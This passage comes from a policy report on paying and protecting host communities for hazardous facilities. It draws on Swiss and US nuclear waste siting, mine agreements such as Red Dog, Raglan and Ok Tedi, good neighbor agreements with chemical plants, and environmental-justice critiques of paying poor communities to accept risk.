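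Swiss opinion polls also suggest that people have no general objection to paying a host. In autumn 2023 the polling firm gfs.bern interviewed 1,006 people across Switzerland and 800 in Nördlich Lägern, Nagra's proposed site. In gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024), 71% of the national sample and 64% of the regional sample agreed that the host region should receive a reward as long as it was not excessive. Support was lower among those who would receive the money, which is odd if people answer from self-interest.

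Nagra commissioned the poll. Its summary, *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, reports that 66% of the national sample and 68% of the regional one said they would accept a repository in their region. These figures are weak evidence of how money affects acceptance, because the pollsters did not compare people who had heard an offer with people who had not. Agreeing that a host deserves something is also easier than agreeing to become one in return for money. The words "not excessive" also encourage people to say yes, and each respondent has to imagine the amount.

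### What has to come before the money

The 1993 Swiss interviews help reconcile the polls with the failed offers. Interviewers asked 206 people living outside Wolfenschiessen to rate seven ways of choosing a repository site from 1 to 6. All seven were limited to technically suitable places. The table gives the share who rated each method 4 or higher.

| Way of choosing the site | Found it acceptable |
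|---|---|
| Government negotiates with suitable communities until one volunteers | 70.4% |
| Experts choose, and the community and canton each have a veto (the procedure at the time) | 57.8% |
| Foreign experts decide | 34.9% |
| National referendum | 33.5% |
| Lottery | 26.2% |
| Government promises generous compensation to willing communities | 20.4% |
| The community that would pay least to avoid the repository gets it | 2.9% |

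Negotiation and generous compensation both leave the final choice to a willing community, but negotiation was more than three times as popular. Under generous compensation, the site is chosen on the basis of money. A negotiated agreement can also include money, but people can regard it as a settlement with a community that has agreed for other reasons. The respondents in 2023 were judging a reward for a region that Nagra had already picked, and almost three-quarters of them believed that geology, and therefore safety, had been fundamental to the choice. The same person could reasonably support that reward and reject an auction.

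Oberholzer-Gee and his co-authors concluded that people accept prices only once they think the wider arrangement is fair. A one-point rise in how fair a siting method seemed typically went with a 10 to 15 point rise in the probability of finding it acceptable, compared with 3 to 7 points for safety. These are correlations, and people who already favoured a repository may have rated every method more kindly. The figures also don't show that safety matters less than fairness, because the interviewers had already ruled out unsuitable sites.

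The 2007 survey in Nidwalden gives some idea of what a fair procedure would include. Supporters and opponents of the Wellenberg project both wanted early and full information, alternative sites, a chance to take part, and money for independent expertise. Nagra had offered voters only one site in both votes, a problem that better compensation could not have fixed. Before the second vote, the canton's own expert committee criticised Nagra for offering no alternative.

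Safety promises can fail too if people don't believe them. Jenkins‐Smith and Kunreuther (2001), in *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities*, ran a telephone experiment with a random nationwide sample of 1,234 people. They asked about a landfill, a prison, an incinerator or a nuclear waste repository, then introduced safety measures and benefits one after another and recorded who changed their mind.

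Some measures that should have been reassuring lowered acceptance because respondents did not find them credible. The order of safety measures and benefits also changed the result significantly, so a developer can't judge a package by adding up the appeal of its parts. People considered different kinds of benefit appropriate for different facilities, and Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther concluded that successful packages address the particular worry a facility causes. If neighbours fear that an incinerator will pollute the air, for example, paying for a health clinic may be more acceptable than paying for a sports hall.

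Nevada residents worried about future generations and the Department of Energy's competence, and cash for present residents addressed neither concern. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended building trust through strict federal standards and local control over how the repository operated before asking anyone to accept it. The Wisconsin survey described earlier also supported this approach.

The case for paying communities instead of individuals is less certain than the case for settling safety and procedure first. In the German experiment, support fell when payments were offered to households, but neither fell nor rose when they were offered to the community. About a fifth of the opponents in the community group said they personally would not benefit. Wolfenschiessen voted yes with compensation promised to the municipality, while its neighbours voted no after the developer offered them the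 same kind of compensation. Paying the community is therefore the safer choice for a developer that has already earned some trust, but it is unlikely to win approval for one that has not.

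## Keeping the promises over decades: mines and chemical plants

Most of the money usually falls due after the community has consented, whether the developer pays a council or individual residents. The community can block the project before construction, but it has no veto once the mine or plant is running. If the developer then breaks a promise, it faces only the losses that others can impose on it.

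Suppose a company has promised a water-treatment upgrade and could save €3 million by skipping it. The host can sue for that sum, with a 50% chance of winning. Even if the host sued every time, the company would pay €1.5 million on average, so breaking the promise would still save it money. An independent inspector who documented the breach would improve the host's chances in court. A landlord with the right to close the site could threaten a loss far above €3 million.

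### Red Dog: a landlord's rising share

Red Dog, one of the world's largest zinc mines, has operated in northwest Alaska since 1989. It stands on land belonging to NANA, a corporation owned by the region's Iñupiat people. NANA at first opposed a mine because its shareholders feared for the wild food they depended on, and for part of the 1970s it had an explicit policy against mineral development, according to *Mining and Sustainable Communities* (2015). After long discussions with residents and mining companies, NANA polled its shareholders in 1979, and most thought a mine could be compatible with their traditional way of life.

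In 1982 NANA signed an agreement with Cominco, which later became part of the Canadian mining company Teck. NANA put the deposit into a partnership rather than selling it. Cominco would manage and finance the partnership, as Giegerich (1985) told Alaskan legislators in *Cominco Red Dog Project*. In return, NANA receives a share of net proceeds, roughly the revenue left after the mine's costs.

The company recovered its capital and operating costs in 2007. Petroleum News reported that this raised NANA's share to 25%, with a further five percentage points every five years. Teck's *2025 Management's Discussion and Analysis* confirms the later increases, gives a ceiling of 50%, and puts the 2025 royalty at US$372 million. At a 40% share, that implies net proceeds of about US$930 million (372 ÷ 0.40). The last column of the table applies each rate to that figure.

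| Rate begins | NANA's share | Payment on net proceeds of US$930 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 25% | US$233 million |
| 2012 | 30% | US$279 million |
| 2017 | 35% | US$326 million |
| October 2022 | 40% | US$372 million |
| October 2027 | 45% | US$419 million |
| October 2032 | 50% | US$465 million |

NANA keeps well under half of this because federal law makes it share most of the royalty with other Alaska Native corporations. Even so, its terms improve more over time than those of any other host in this report. But the higher rates come late. NANA received smaller royalties for 18 years before the 25% rate began, and it would never have received that rate if the mine had closed after 15 years. The 50% rate is due in October 2032, the year Teck expects the current mine to close.

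Teck forecasts that Red Dog's zinc production will fall from 463,000 tonnes in 2025 to between 230,000 and 270,000 tonnes in 2028, and stay near that level until closure. If net proceeds fell in line with zinc production, a 45% share in 2028 would bring NANA about US$226 million, well below the 2025 payment at the lower rate.

A share of net proceeds also depends on what the company deducts. Every extra US$10 million of costs that Teck deducts reduces NANA's share by US$4 million at the current rate. A share of revenue would be harder for the company to reduce, though it could lead a mine to close when metal prices were low. NANA has some protection because it can monitor Teck through a joint management committee. NANA appoints six of the committee's twelve members, and the committee holds four regular meetings a year, according to Teck's *Sustainable Mining through Collaborative Governance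 at Red Dog Operations*.

But NANA, as the landlord, takes 40% of the proceeds, so it has its own reasons to keep the mine open. The president of its development company once warned shareholders that losing Red Dog's income would bring "some real financial hardships". NANA therefore has a strong motive to check Teck's accounts and a weaker one to halt production over pollution. Villagers who live on caribou and fish might weigh the income against the pollution differently.

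The royalty's future depends partly on where Teck mines next. Teck hopes to extend the mine's life with deposits 10 to 20 kilometres away. According to *Red Dog Mine*, a presentation by Teck adviser Schuerch, these deposits lie on state mining claims that Teck wholly owns. NANA would not own that ore, so it would have less bargaining power than it had when it won the 1982 terms. But Teck would probably still want to use the existing plant and road, and the mine site is on NANA's land.

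### The power to tax

The Northwest Arctic Borough, the region's local government, shows how a public body can regain leverage long after a mine opens. For more than 25 years, Teck paid it a negotiated sum in place of taxes. The borough then imposed a severance tax, a tax on minerals taken out of the ground. Teck objected in *Red Dog PILT Information* that this would more than triple the mine's annual payment and put jobs at risk, and it took legal action.

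The two sides settled in 2017. Teck agreed to pay US$20 million to US$26 million a year for ten years, according to Alaska Public Media's *Northwest Arctic Borough to receive almost $200 million over 10 years* (2017). Part of the money would go into a fund for the Northwest Arctic Borough's 11 villages. The fund would start with US$11 million and then receive US$4 million to US$8 million a year, depending on the mine's gross profit. In exchange, the borough exempted Red Dog from the severance tax for those ten years. Teck also dropped its case.

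The borough could no longer veto the mine, but it could make it more expensive to run, and Teck could not move it. By contrast, TVO won its tax appeal in a similar dispute in Eurajoki. The ten-year limit also helps the borough. The deal ran from January 2016, so its terms came up for renewal after 2025, whereas Ignace has fixed its payments until 2105.

Alaska's state government asked for a different kind of security when Cominco wanted it to finance a road and port that would cost about US$150 million. In 1985 Cominco offered to guarantee the tolls that would repay most of this, and to repay the state even if the company postponed the mine. Its parent company backed the offer with its own assets of more than US$2 billion. This backing matters because companies often run mines through subsidiaries, which cannot keep even clearly written promises if they have no money.

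### Raglan: profit sharing without owning the mine

The Raglan nickel mine is in the far north of Quebec, about 100 kilometres south of the Inuit village of Salluit. On 28 February 1995, before the mine opened, Inuit leaders and the mining company Falconbridge signed an impact and benefit agreement. Such agreements are host community benefit agreements for mines or similar projects, usually with an Indigenous nation. Nunatsiaq News' *The Raglan Agreement at 20* describes the Raglan agreement as the first in Canada between a mining company and an Indigenous group.

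The list of parties is itself a safeguard. Makivik Corporation's *The Raglan Agreement* (1995), a draft from the month before the signing, names five Inuit parties: the village and landholding corporations of Salluit and Kangiqsujuaq, and Makivik, which represents the Inuit of the whole region. A party to a contract can normally sue to enforce it, so the villages did not have to rely on Makivik to defend them. Falconbridge joined as an intervening party alongside the subsidiary that would run the mine, which made it harder for the parent company to claim that the promises bound only the subsidiary.

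The company agreed to share profits and to pay into a trust fund over 18 years. It paid Makivik C$9.3 million in 2006 and C$16.7 million in 2007, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Raglan Mine*. A village that hired teachers after this 80% rise could have to dismiss them when nickel prices fell. A trust can even out the income by saving in good years.

Other promises don't depend on profit. Qualified local Inuit workers and businesses get preference in hiring and contracting. Glencore's *The Raglan Agreement* (2025) puts the mine's Inuit payroll at C$18 million a year and says Inuit-owned businesses supply a quarter of its contracted services. These are the company's own figures, published for an anniversary, and they don't show how senior the jobs are. Still, the annual wages exceed the profit-sharing payment of either 2006 or 2007, before adjusting for inflation.

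A joint committee oversees the agreement and discusses environmental concerns several times a year. Half its members are Inuit and half come from the company, and Inuit also take part in environmental monitoring, according to Makivvik. Because neither side can outvote the other, the company can't impose a decision through the committee, but it can block one it dislikes. If the two sides disagree about whether dust from the mine is harming lichen, for instance, the committee can only talk until the dispute goes to an outside party, such as an arbitrator or a court.

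The agreement has survived for 30 years and outlasted the company that signed it. Glencore now owns the mine and still shares profits with Inuit communities. Makivvik and Glencore both describe the relationship warmly, as parties to a deal tend to do, but the agreement's survival is evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions.

### Ok Tedi: benefits in exchange for the right to sue

Ok Tedi, a copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea's Western Province, opened in 1984 with the Australian company BHP as operator. A landslide had wrecked the site of its planned waste dam, and the government let the mine run without one. Each year the mine released tens of millions of tonnes of waste rock and tailings (finely ground ore left after processing) into the river system. The sediment raised the riverbed, flooded gardens and killed forest far downstream.

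Villagers sued BHP in Melbourne in 1994. The company settled in 1996, promising to pay compensation and to contain the tailings if it could find a practical way. It dredged part of the river but built no containment system, and in 1999 it acknowledged that the damage was worse than it had expected. Villagers went back to court in 2000, arguing that BHP had broken the settlement, but ended the case in 2004 without winning containment. Requiring containment only if it was practical had allowed BHP to avoid the term that mattered most to people on the river.

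By then, communities along the river had made a different bargain by signing Community Mine Continuation Agreements under a 2001 Act of Parliament. BHP had wanted to leave, and the government had wanted to keep a mine that earned much of the country's export income. In exchange for money and development projects, the communities accepted that the mine would continue and gave up claims over the damage. The Act made a representative's signature binding on the whole community, including members who had not agreed.

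The payments compensated villages for a harm that was still growing. A village that signed in 2001 could not know how much more sediment would arrive, and it gave up the lawsuit through which it could have sought more money. Ignace's waiver has the same weakness, though Ignace signed before any waste arrived, while the Ok Tedi villages signed after their river was damaged. Refusing would not have restored the river, so the villages' consent is poor evidence that the payment was enough.

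A review in 2006 and 2007 reopened the terms, increased the package considerably and reserved at least 10% of it for women, who had little say in the first round. The review could correct a low price, but it could not restore the claims the villages had released.

BHP left in 2002 by giving its 52% stake in the mine to a new company, the PNG Sustainable Development Program, registered in Singapore. The company was to spend a third of its income from the mine on current projects and save the rest for the years after closure. It also agreed to protect BHP against certain claims, so some of the money meant for the people of the province was held in reserve to cover claims against the firm that had polluted their river.

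The arrangement built up savings of more than US$1 billion. In 2013, Papua New Guinea's parliament cancelled the company's shares in the mine, which had grown to about 63%, and took the mine into state ownership without paying for them. The government objected that BHP still had influence over the company. The same legislation removed BHP's protection from lawsuits. But the savings were held abroad, and in 2019 the High Court in Singapore rejected the state's claim to control the company that managed them.

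So the savings survived, but the shares were lost because a parliament can cancel shares in a mine on its own territory. A trust can protect money from a mining company that changes its mind. Holding the savings abroad also protected them from the government, but it put them under the control of directors whom the villagers had not chosen and could not remove.

### Good neighbor agreements

People who live beside a chemical plant, often in poor or minority neighbourhoods, rarely own its land or shares, but they can object to its permits, sue it or embarrass it. In a good neighbor agreement, the company makes binding promises to residents' groups, which usually agree in return to support the plant or not to sue. These contracts appeared in the United States in the late 1970s, and the government is normally not a party. *Preventing Disaster Through Corporate-Community Agreements* (El-Jourbagy,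 Marek and Todd, 2025) reviews the legal research on them and argues that they are most valuable for preventing accidents.

Some clauses let residents inspect a site and take samples, and one mining company agreed to repay citizen groups up to US$135,000 a year for sampling. Other clauses require a plant to limit its emissions, stop using a particular chemical or prepare plans for spills and fires. At a Harvard Industries factory in New Jersey, the agreement gave workers the power to shut down dangerous operations. This power is stronger than a right to inspect, because a resident who finds a leak must still persuade the company to stop it.

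In 1992 a Rhone-Poulenc chemical plant released sulphur dioxide in Manchester, Texas. An environmental group then obtained an agreement that required an environmental audit and set up a supervisory panel, whose members the community would choose. The company also agreed to terms on accident prevention and emergency response. The panel was more independent than Raglan's half-and-half committee because Rhone-Poulenc did not pick its members. Showing that the plant became safer would take more than the contract. It would require comparing the plant's accidents before and after the agreement, or with those at similar plants that had no agreement.

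Chevron settled a lawsuit by community organisations in Richmond, California, by installing leakless valves at its refinery there and paying the community US$5 million. Unlike a right to inspect, the valves remain useful even if residents stop being involved. But the settlement addressed only some of the refinery's hazards. In 2012 a corroded pipe failed there, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment after the fire that followed.

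Rhone-Poulenc made its promises after an accident, and Chevron made its promises to end a lawsuit. A company may refuse even to meet a neighbourhood that has neither. El-Jourbagy and colleagues accept that poor communities have little leverage and that a threat to delay a project is often all they have. They recommend that communities organise and fight, and that permitting authorities and courts take their claims seriously. That is sensible, but it means a private agreement works best where public bodies already do their job. Critics they cite add that these agreements move the cost of policing pollution from regulators to people who can least afford it.

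### Who signs, and who can go to court

A contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something up. What the residents give up is harder to identify than what the company does, because a coalition can promise not to sue only on behalf of its own members. Critics of the 2005 agreement for the Atlantic Yards arena in Brooklyn said that the coalition did not represent the area, and one commentator doubted for the same reason that it had given the developer anything of legal value. But according to another legal analysis, a promise to testify in favour of a project or not to oppose it should count as consideration.

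Companies therefore want a signatory that can bind everyone. At Ok Tedi the law gave them one, which bound villagers who had never agreed. It is safer for each group to sign for itself and give up only its own claims. The company then gets less certainty and will probably pay less, but no resident loses the right to sue because someone else signed.

The right to sue under the agreement matters just as much. Contracts between developers and communities rarely specify whether residents who did not sign can enforce them. If the only signatory is a coalition that later dissolves, nobody may have standing (the legal right to bring a case). Neighbours also need a clause that binds any later owner of the plant. Without one, a sale could leave them with a contract against a company that no longer runs the plant.

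Even a valid contract fails if its terms are too vague. The developer of a Los Angeles sports complex promised "reasonable efforts" to maintain permanent jobs, and a study found several provisions of the agreement ambiguous or deliberately non-binding. By contrast, New York requires solar developers to pay their host communities US$500 per megawatt a year for the first ten years. A 100-megawatt solar farm therefore owes US$50,000 a year, and it is easy to check whether it has paid.

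American courts have said very little about any of this. El-Jourbagy and colleagues searched reported federal cases in January 2025 and found nine that mentioned community benefit agreements and one that mentioned good neighbor agreements. None dealt with whether such contracts can be enforced. They took the lack of lawsuits as a sign that the agreements reduce conflict, but it could equally mean that residents can't afford to sue, or that lawyers have told them their contracts are too weak. The search also left out state courts, which hear most contract disputes.

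### Strong and weak agreements

Comparisons across many agreements suggest that how well a community is organised matters at least as much as how its agreement is drafted. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist, compared 45 agreements between Aboriginal peoples and mining companies in Australia. He scored their environmental clauses from −1 (the agreement takes away rights the community already had) to 6 (the community can act on its own when it sees a problem). The quality varied enormously, and communities backed by strong regional organisations tended to do better. A duty not to criticise the project, like the one Ignace accepted, would pull an agreement towards the bottom of that scale.

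Dowdy, Cohen and Maduakolam (2023) reached a similar view in a guide for the EFI Foundation, an American energy research group. They interviewed more than 25 people involved in nine negotiations over projects including mines, wind farms and fossil-fuel infrastructure. One participant said it would be tough to build a grassroots organisation and negotiate an agreement at the same time. Access to lawyers and engineers could decide the outcome. New York towns can get some of the fees for these experts paid for them, but another interviewee doubted that every town knew this. The interviews are more useful for understanding how negotiations work than which agreements last, because they don't measure whether companies kept their promises.

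Some agreements in the study also protected the developer more than the host, including one that shielded the company from "any and all claims". Where a local council was the only community signatory, the agreement more often provided a lump sum with no specified purpose, and Dowdy and colleagues warned that this could leave residents with little benefit. They don't mention one advantage of a lump sum, which is that a company cannot later withhold money it has already paid. The council can still waste the money, so it is better for the company to pay early into a fund with spending rules.

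Early payment matters most for closure, because a mine can need care long after it stops earning money. Suppose treating a closed mine's water will cost €5 million a year indefinitely. At a return of 2% above inflation, the fund must hold €250 million on the day the mine closes (5 ÷ 0.02). A company that starts saving 20 years before closure has to set aside about €10.3 million a year. If it waits until the last five years, it needs about €48 million a year, just as the ore is running out. A share of profits like NANA's cannot cover the treatment by itself, since it stops when the profits do. The money has to be held outside the company before closure, so that creditors cannot reach it if the company goes bankrupt.

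## Environmental-justice objections and the replies

A good contract can protect a host community for decades after it accepts a mine or a chemical plant, but environmental-justice critics ask whether the developer should have offered money at all. They are concerned about which communities tend to receive such offers and how little acceptance may prove. Some also hold that certain harms should never be part of a bargain.

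### Paying the poor to take the risk

In *Dumping in Dixie*, the sociologist Robert Bullard (2000) asked whether society should pay "those who are less fortunate" to carry risks that other people can afford to avoid. He feared that compensation would widen existing inequalities, because the people most tempted by the money already live with the most pollution.

His evidence came from a survey of 523 randomly chosen Black household heads in five communities in the southern United States, each with an industrial facility close to its homes.

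| Community | Facility | Earned under $15,000 | Put jobs before the environment | Thought benefits far outweighed the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Dallas, Texas | Lead smelter | 87.5% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Emelle, Alabama | Hazardous waste landfill | 83.2% | 41.0% | 38.2% |
| Alsen, Louisiana | Hazardous waste facilities | 63.8% | 19.0% | 13.2% |
| Institute, West Virginia | Chemical plant | 51.7% | 16.9% | 35.9% |
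| Northwood Manor, Houston | Municipal landfill | 23.0% | 23.0% | 18.8% |

The two poorest communities were the most willing to put jobs first, as Bullard's objection would predict. But even in West Dallas, about half the respondents did not think they had come out ahead. The promised jobs had also often failed to appear. Across the whole sample, 62% of respondents saw no improvement in local employment, as did 91% of those in Northwood Manor.

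The residents had little say in the siting, so their answers are good evidence against vague promises of jobs and tax revenue, but weaker evidence against an enforceable agreement that a community has negotiated for itself.

The law professor Vicki Been took up Bullard's question in *Compensated Siting Proposals* (1994). The main argument for payment is that banning it may leave a poor community with the facility and no money. Suppose a company can put a landfill in a poor county or a rich one, and land in the poor county costs €2 million less. If it doesn't have to pay the neighbours, it builds in the poor county and they get nothing. If the law made it pay €3 million to whichever county became the host, it would still choose the poor one, but that county would get €3 million along with the landfill.

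If the poor county has a veto, a ban hurts it in a different way. The county will probably refuse a landfill that brings no money, and so lose a deal that its residents might have preferred to their current situation.

Poor communities do not necessarily receive low payments either. At US municipal landfills, host payments are much larger where residents participate directly in the negotiations or where the state sets a minimum. Once analysts account for those factors, a community's race and income explain little of the difference in payments. The evidence from the Wisconsin landfills described earlier is consistent with this.

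These replies are most convincing when the facility would have gone to the poor community anyway, and less so when the money attracts the host. In *Nuclear Waste and Native America*, Gowda and Easterling (1998) asked whether poor communities should have to volunteer for nuclear waste to reach a basic level of well-being. No siting contract can settle that complaint about the distribution of wealth, but a developer who profits from the inequality bears some responsibility for it.

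### Who lives near hazardous facilities

Whether facilities go to poor and minority areas even without any payment is partly an empirical question. In 1987 a United Church of Christ commission published the first national study of it. The study found that race predicted the location of US waste facilities better than poverty, land values or home ownership did, according to Bullard's *Environmental Justice in the 21st Century*. Rollins College course notes titled *Commission for Racial Justice* record that minorities averaged 38% of the population in communities with several facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills, compared with 12% in communities with no facility.

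The study compared populations at one date, so it can't establish whether the high minority share came before or after the facilities. Suppose a landfill opens in a neighbourhood where 20% of residents belong to a minority. House prices fall, some better-off white families leave, and poorer minority families move in because the housing is cheap. Twenty years later the minority share is 40%, and a map of the area looks the same as if the company had picked a neighbourhood that was already 40% minority.

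In another 1994 article, Vicki Been used census figures from when facilities opened to test whether they had been sited in minority neighbourhoods or the neighbourhoods had changed afterwards. Four landfills in the South had opened in places that were already disproportionately Black, and the Black share there later fell. She found evidence of both processes in Houston, where landfills had opened in Black neighbourhoods that then became poorer and more heavily Black. In 1997 she and Francis Gupta extended the work to hazardous waste facilities across the country. They found no substantial evidence that those opened in the 1970s and 1980s had been sited disproportionately in Black areas, though they did find it for Hispanic areas. They also found little sign that minorities had moved in afterwards.

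In 2015, Paul Mohai and Robin Saha found instead that hazardous waste facilities had gone disproportionately to places where poor and minority residents already lived, and that white residents had often begun leaving before the facility arrived. The findings differ partly because Been and Gupta looked at the census tract containing each facility, while Mohai and Saha counted people within a set distance of it. The distance method is better because a plant at the edge of a tract also exposes people across the boundary, so the later result deserves more weight.

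In a 1995 study, the economist James Hamilton compared three explanations for where US hazardous waste firms planned to expand: racial prejudice, residents' lower willingness to pay for a clean environment, and a lower likelihood that residents would organise against the plant. The last explanation fitted best. Hamilton used voter turnout as a sign of how much resistance to expect, and firms tended to plan expansions where turnout was low.

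Hamilton's result partly supports the reply to Bullard, because it suggests that firms seek out weak communities even when they pay them nothing. But it also suggests that money alone would not remove the cause. A community that can't organise to oppose a plant will probably struggle to negotiate with its owner.

Some hazardous facilities are in better-off areas. Schroer (2022), in *Host Communities and Nuclear Energy*, reports that incomes within five miles of US nuclear power plants average almost $9,000 more than in the surrounding counties, and that the Black share of the population is lower. Some of these areas had relatively large Black populations when construction began, but the share could fall over time. By contrast, counties where companies mine uranium or process it into fuel have more poverty than neighbouring areas, and the mining counties had larger Native American and Hispanic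 populations from the start. At least 500 uranium mines on Navajo land still need to be cleaned up.

A reactor brings its host well-paid jobs and a large tax base, which helps explain why Eurajoki became one of Finland's richest municipalities. Much of the historical harm from nuclear power has instead fallen on communities near uranium mines, which get neither benefit from a mine once it is abandoned. An agreement that covers only the reactor's host leaves those communities out.

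Later migration also affects who gets paid. A lump sum goes to the people who live near a landfill when it opens. A family that moves in ten years later may pay less rent but gets no share of money that the council has already spent.

### Consent given in need or on poor information

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette denies that a community's acceptance is enough to justify the risk. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), she argued against permanently burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain and counted the lack of informed consent among the questionable assumptions behind the government's risk assessments.

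One of her examples is Maxey Flats, a burial site for low-level radioactive waste in Kentucky. Officials assured citizens that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Less than ten years after the site opened, plutonium had travelled two miles beyond it. Anyone who had accepted the site because of that assurance would have agreed to a far smaller risk than the real one. The case shows that a host can listen carefully to experts and still be badly informed. It doesn't predict how a modern repository would perform, because workers at Maxey Flats buried the waste without canisters and in different rock.

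In *Environmental Justice* (2002), Shrader-Frechette applied medicine's standard of informed consent to a uranium enrichment plant planned near Homer, Louisiana. Under that standard, a patient must know the relevant facts, understand them and be free to refuse. The plant would have stood between two small Black communities, Forest Grove and Center Springs, but the company had consulted leaders in Homer, several miles away. Bullard testified that Black residents made up, on average, about 28% of the population within a mile of the 78 sites first considered, and 97% at the final site. A federal licensing board refused the licence in 1997, partly because it thought racial bias might have influenced the choice of site. The regulator's commissioners overturned that part of the ruling the next year, but the company withdrew.

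Residents raised similar complaints about Louisiana's chemical and waste industries. In *A Taxonomy of Environmental Justice*, Kuehn (2000) discloses that he helped prepare civil-rights complaints over four facilities in the state. The four included a plastics plant that the chemical company Shintech planned in Convent and a facility in Alsen, one of Bullard's five communities. Shintech gave up the Convent site in 1998 and built a smaller plant elsewhere in Louisiana.

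These cases are a strong argument against treating a mayor's approval as the neighbours' consent, but they don't show that a poor community can never give valid consent. If a host lacks information, a developer or government can pay for independent advice, as Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund did for Östhammar. In the early 1990s, the US government also offered grants to communities that might want to host temporary storage for spent nuclear fuel. The first grant was $100,000, the second was $200,000, and a third stage provided $2.8 million for deeper studies. Communities could accept a grant and later withdraw.

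Ellen Long Turkey Wright of the Lower Brule Sioux Tribe called the grants a trap, because a tribe that had accepted federal money would find it hard to send the officials away. Eight of the thirteen tribes that received the first grant then dropped out, which partly answers her objection. But the tribes that continued faced a larger offer at each stage, and the figures don't show how free they felt to refuse it.

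Gowda and Easterling suggest that residents who badly need the income may look harder at the real risks than outsiders who have nothing at stake. The Mescalero Apache used their grants to hire technical experts and visit similar storage sites.

A right to withdraw also helps, as long as it lasts. Shrader-Frechette herself proposed storing the waste for about a century in facilities negotiated with the host, where it could be monitored and retrieved. If new evidence showed a danger, someone could still move the waste. A host that discovers a problem after the repository is sealed has far fewer options.

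A contract that lets the host demand removal of retrievable waste is worth little if no other place will take the waste. Members of the Prairie Island Indian Community in Minnesota live about 600 yards from spent fuel that the federal government promised to remove. Schroer reports that the store has instead tripled in size. The host therefore also needs a payment that rises with each year of delay.

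Long experience with an industry doesn't necessarily settle residents' doubts either. Vilhunen, Kojo and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of justice influencing community acceptance of spent nuclear fuel disposal*, surveyed 454 people in Eurajoki and Pyhäjoki, two Finnish municipalities under consideration for a second repository. Residents of Eurajoki, which had far more experience of nuclear waste, expressed more mistrust, saw more unfairness in the procedure, and were no more accepting of the repository. Planning was at an early stage, and the survey did not ask about the repository that Eurajoki's council had approved in 2000. The result still counts against the idea that familiarity explains why nuclear towns accept these facilities, and it suggests that a council can approve one while many residents remain distrustful.

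### The storage offers to Native American nations

The federal grants accompanied a search for a volunteer to host the temporary storage site. In 1987 Congress created the Office of the Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a willing state, county or tribe. David Leroy, who ran the office from 1990, promised that candidates could withdraw at any time before submitting a proposal to Congress. He said that the technology, the size of the site and the oversight were negotiable, and he wanted communities to settle their safety concerns before discussing money.

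No governor volunteered. Four counties applied for grants, but Leroy would deal with a county only if its governor agreed. The governors of Wyoming and Utah let studies begin and then stopped them. In Grant County, North Dakota, the commissioners applied without formally consulting residents, who voted all three out of office. The new commissioners kept the $100,000 grant and ended the study.

Governors had no such power over tribes, which have their own sovereignty under federal law. Twenty-four tribes applied, fewer than 5% of those eligible, and four remained committed as the studies became more detailed. Critics accused Leroy of targeting Native Americans, and one activist called the search "toxic racism". In 1990 just over half of Native Americans living on reservations had incomes below the poverty line.

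Leroy's rules treated tribes politely and let them refuse. The problem was that a governor could block a county whose leaders had agreed, so only tribes could carry an agreement through. Gowda and Easterling argue that if officials could have predicted this, critics might fairly call the procedure a ruse. The negotiator's office seems to have known how it looked. It approved about $1 million for public meetings in Riverton, Wyoming, and a Mescalero representative was told that this was partly to avoid charges of environmental racism. In *Voluntary siting and equity*, Easterling and Gowda (2000) later judged the process "substantially flawed" in practice, although its designers had meant it to be fair.

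Consent within a tribe was also disputed. The Sac and Fox Nation's elected council acted under the Nation's constitution when it applied for a grant, but many members felt it had acted without them. One of them, Grace Thorpe, collected enough signatures to force a meeting in January 1992, where members voted by a wide margin to withdraw.

The Mescalero Apache of New Mexico rejected the store by 490 votes to 362 in a January 1995 referendum. Supporters then used a rule that let 200 members call another vote, and in March the tribe approved it by 593 to 372. The no vote fell by 118, so at least that many opponents changed their minds or stayed away. Between the two votes, the tribal government campaigned, saying it was correcting misinformation from outside activists.

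Reopening a decision can be reasonable, since people are allowed to change their minds. But the rejection lasted about five weeks, while the approval would have let the tribe accept fuel for 40 years. A fairer rule would have required a longer wait before the second vote, or given opponents an equally easy way to reopen the approval.

The Mescalero leadership accused its critics, mostly white environmentalists, of paternalism, and said that outsiders who questioned the tribe's decision were themselves being racist. The tribe already ran a casino and a ski resort and had reason to trust its own business judgement. Its draft terms with a group of power companies were also careful. The companies would keep ownership of the waste and much of the liability. The tribe would take only a fraction of their fuel, so that they and the government would still need a permanent repository. In return the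 tribe expected jobs and about $50 million a year for 20 years, according to Gowda and Easterling.

New Mexico's politicians tried to take that choice away from the Mescalero. Congress cancelled the grants in October 1993 and later let the negotiator's office expire, because it looked as if a volunteer might be found. The Mescalero kept negotiating with the power companies until talks broke down over money in 1996.

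The same companies then turned to the Skull Valley Band of Goshute in Utah. The band had few other prospects after settlers forced it to move and damaged the surrounding land. Schroer cites a case study in which storage appeared as "the only choice left for the tribe to survive". Federal regulators licensed the storage facility in 2006, but the Interior Department blocked it that year after strong opposition from Utah, and the companies never built it.

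Sovereignty is a good reply to outsiders who would protect a tribe from its own decision, but not to the 372 Mescalero voters who said no and would have lived with the waste anyway. An election also doesn't fully settle whether a tribe consents, because a 1934 federal law introduced the council system in many tribes, and some traditionalists refuse to vote in council elections. People in the nearby town of Ruidoso also feared for their health and livelihoods, and they had no vote.

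### Payment after the decision

Some communities receive money only after a hazard has been imposed on them. Taiwan's government began shipping low-level nuclear waste to Orchid Island, home of the Indigenous Tao people, in 1982. Many islanders say officials told them the construction was for a fish cannery. The island held about 100,000 barrels of waste when protests stopped the shipments in 1996.

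The state power company, Taipower, has since paid for household electricity and local projects. In 2019 the government offered the islanders about NT$2.55 billion in compensation for past storage. Tao groups protested that they wanted the waste removed, and the offer included no removal date.

People who use free electricity from Taipower have not agreed to the waste by doing so, since refusing the electricity would not remove any of the waste. The payments can still make later objections look ungrateful. They also give some residents and local officials a reason to keep the arrangement, which may divide a community that had been united against the site.

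In Bullard's survey, about 77% of respondents had come to accept that the facility would probably stay for some time, but 74% were angry that it was there. A researcher who asked only whether people expected it to remain could have mistaken resignation for consent and reported broad acceptance. In West Dallas, residents won a multimillion-dollar settlement and the lead smelter closed, but nobody had cleaned up the site when Bullard wrote.

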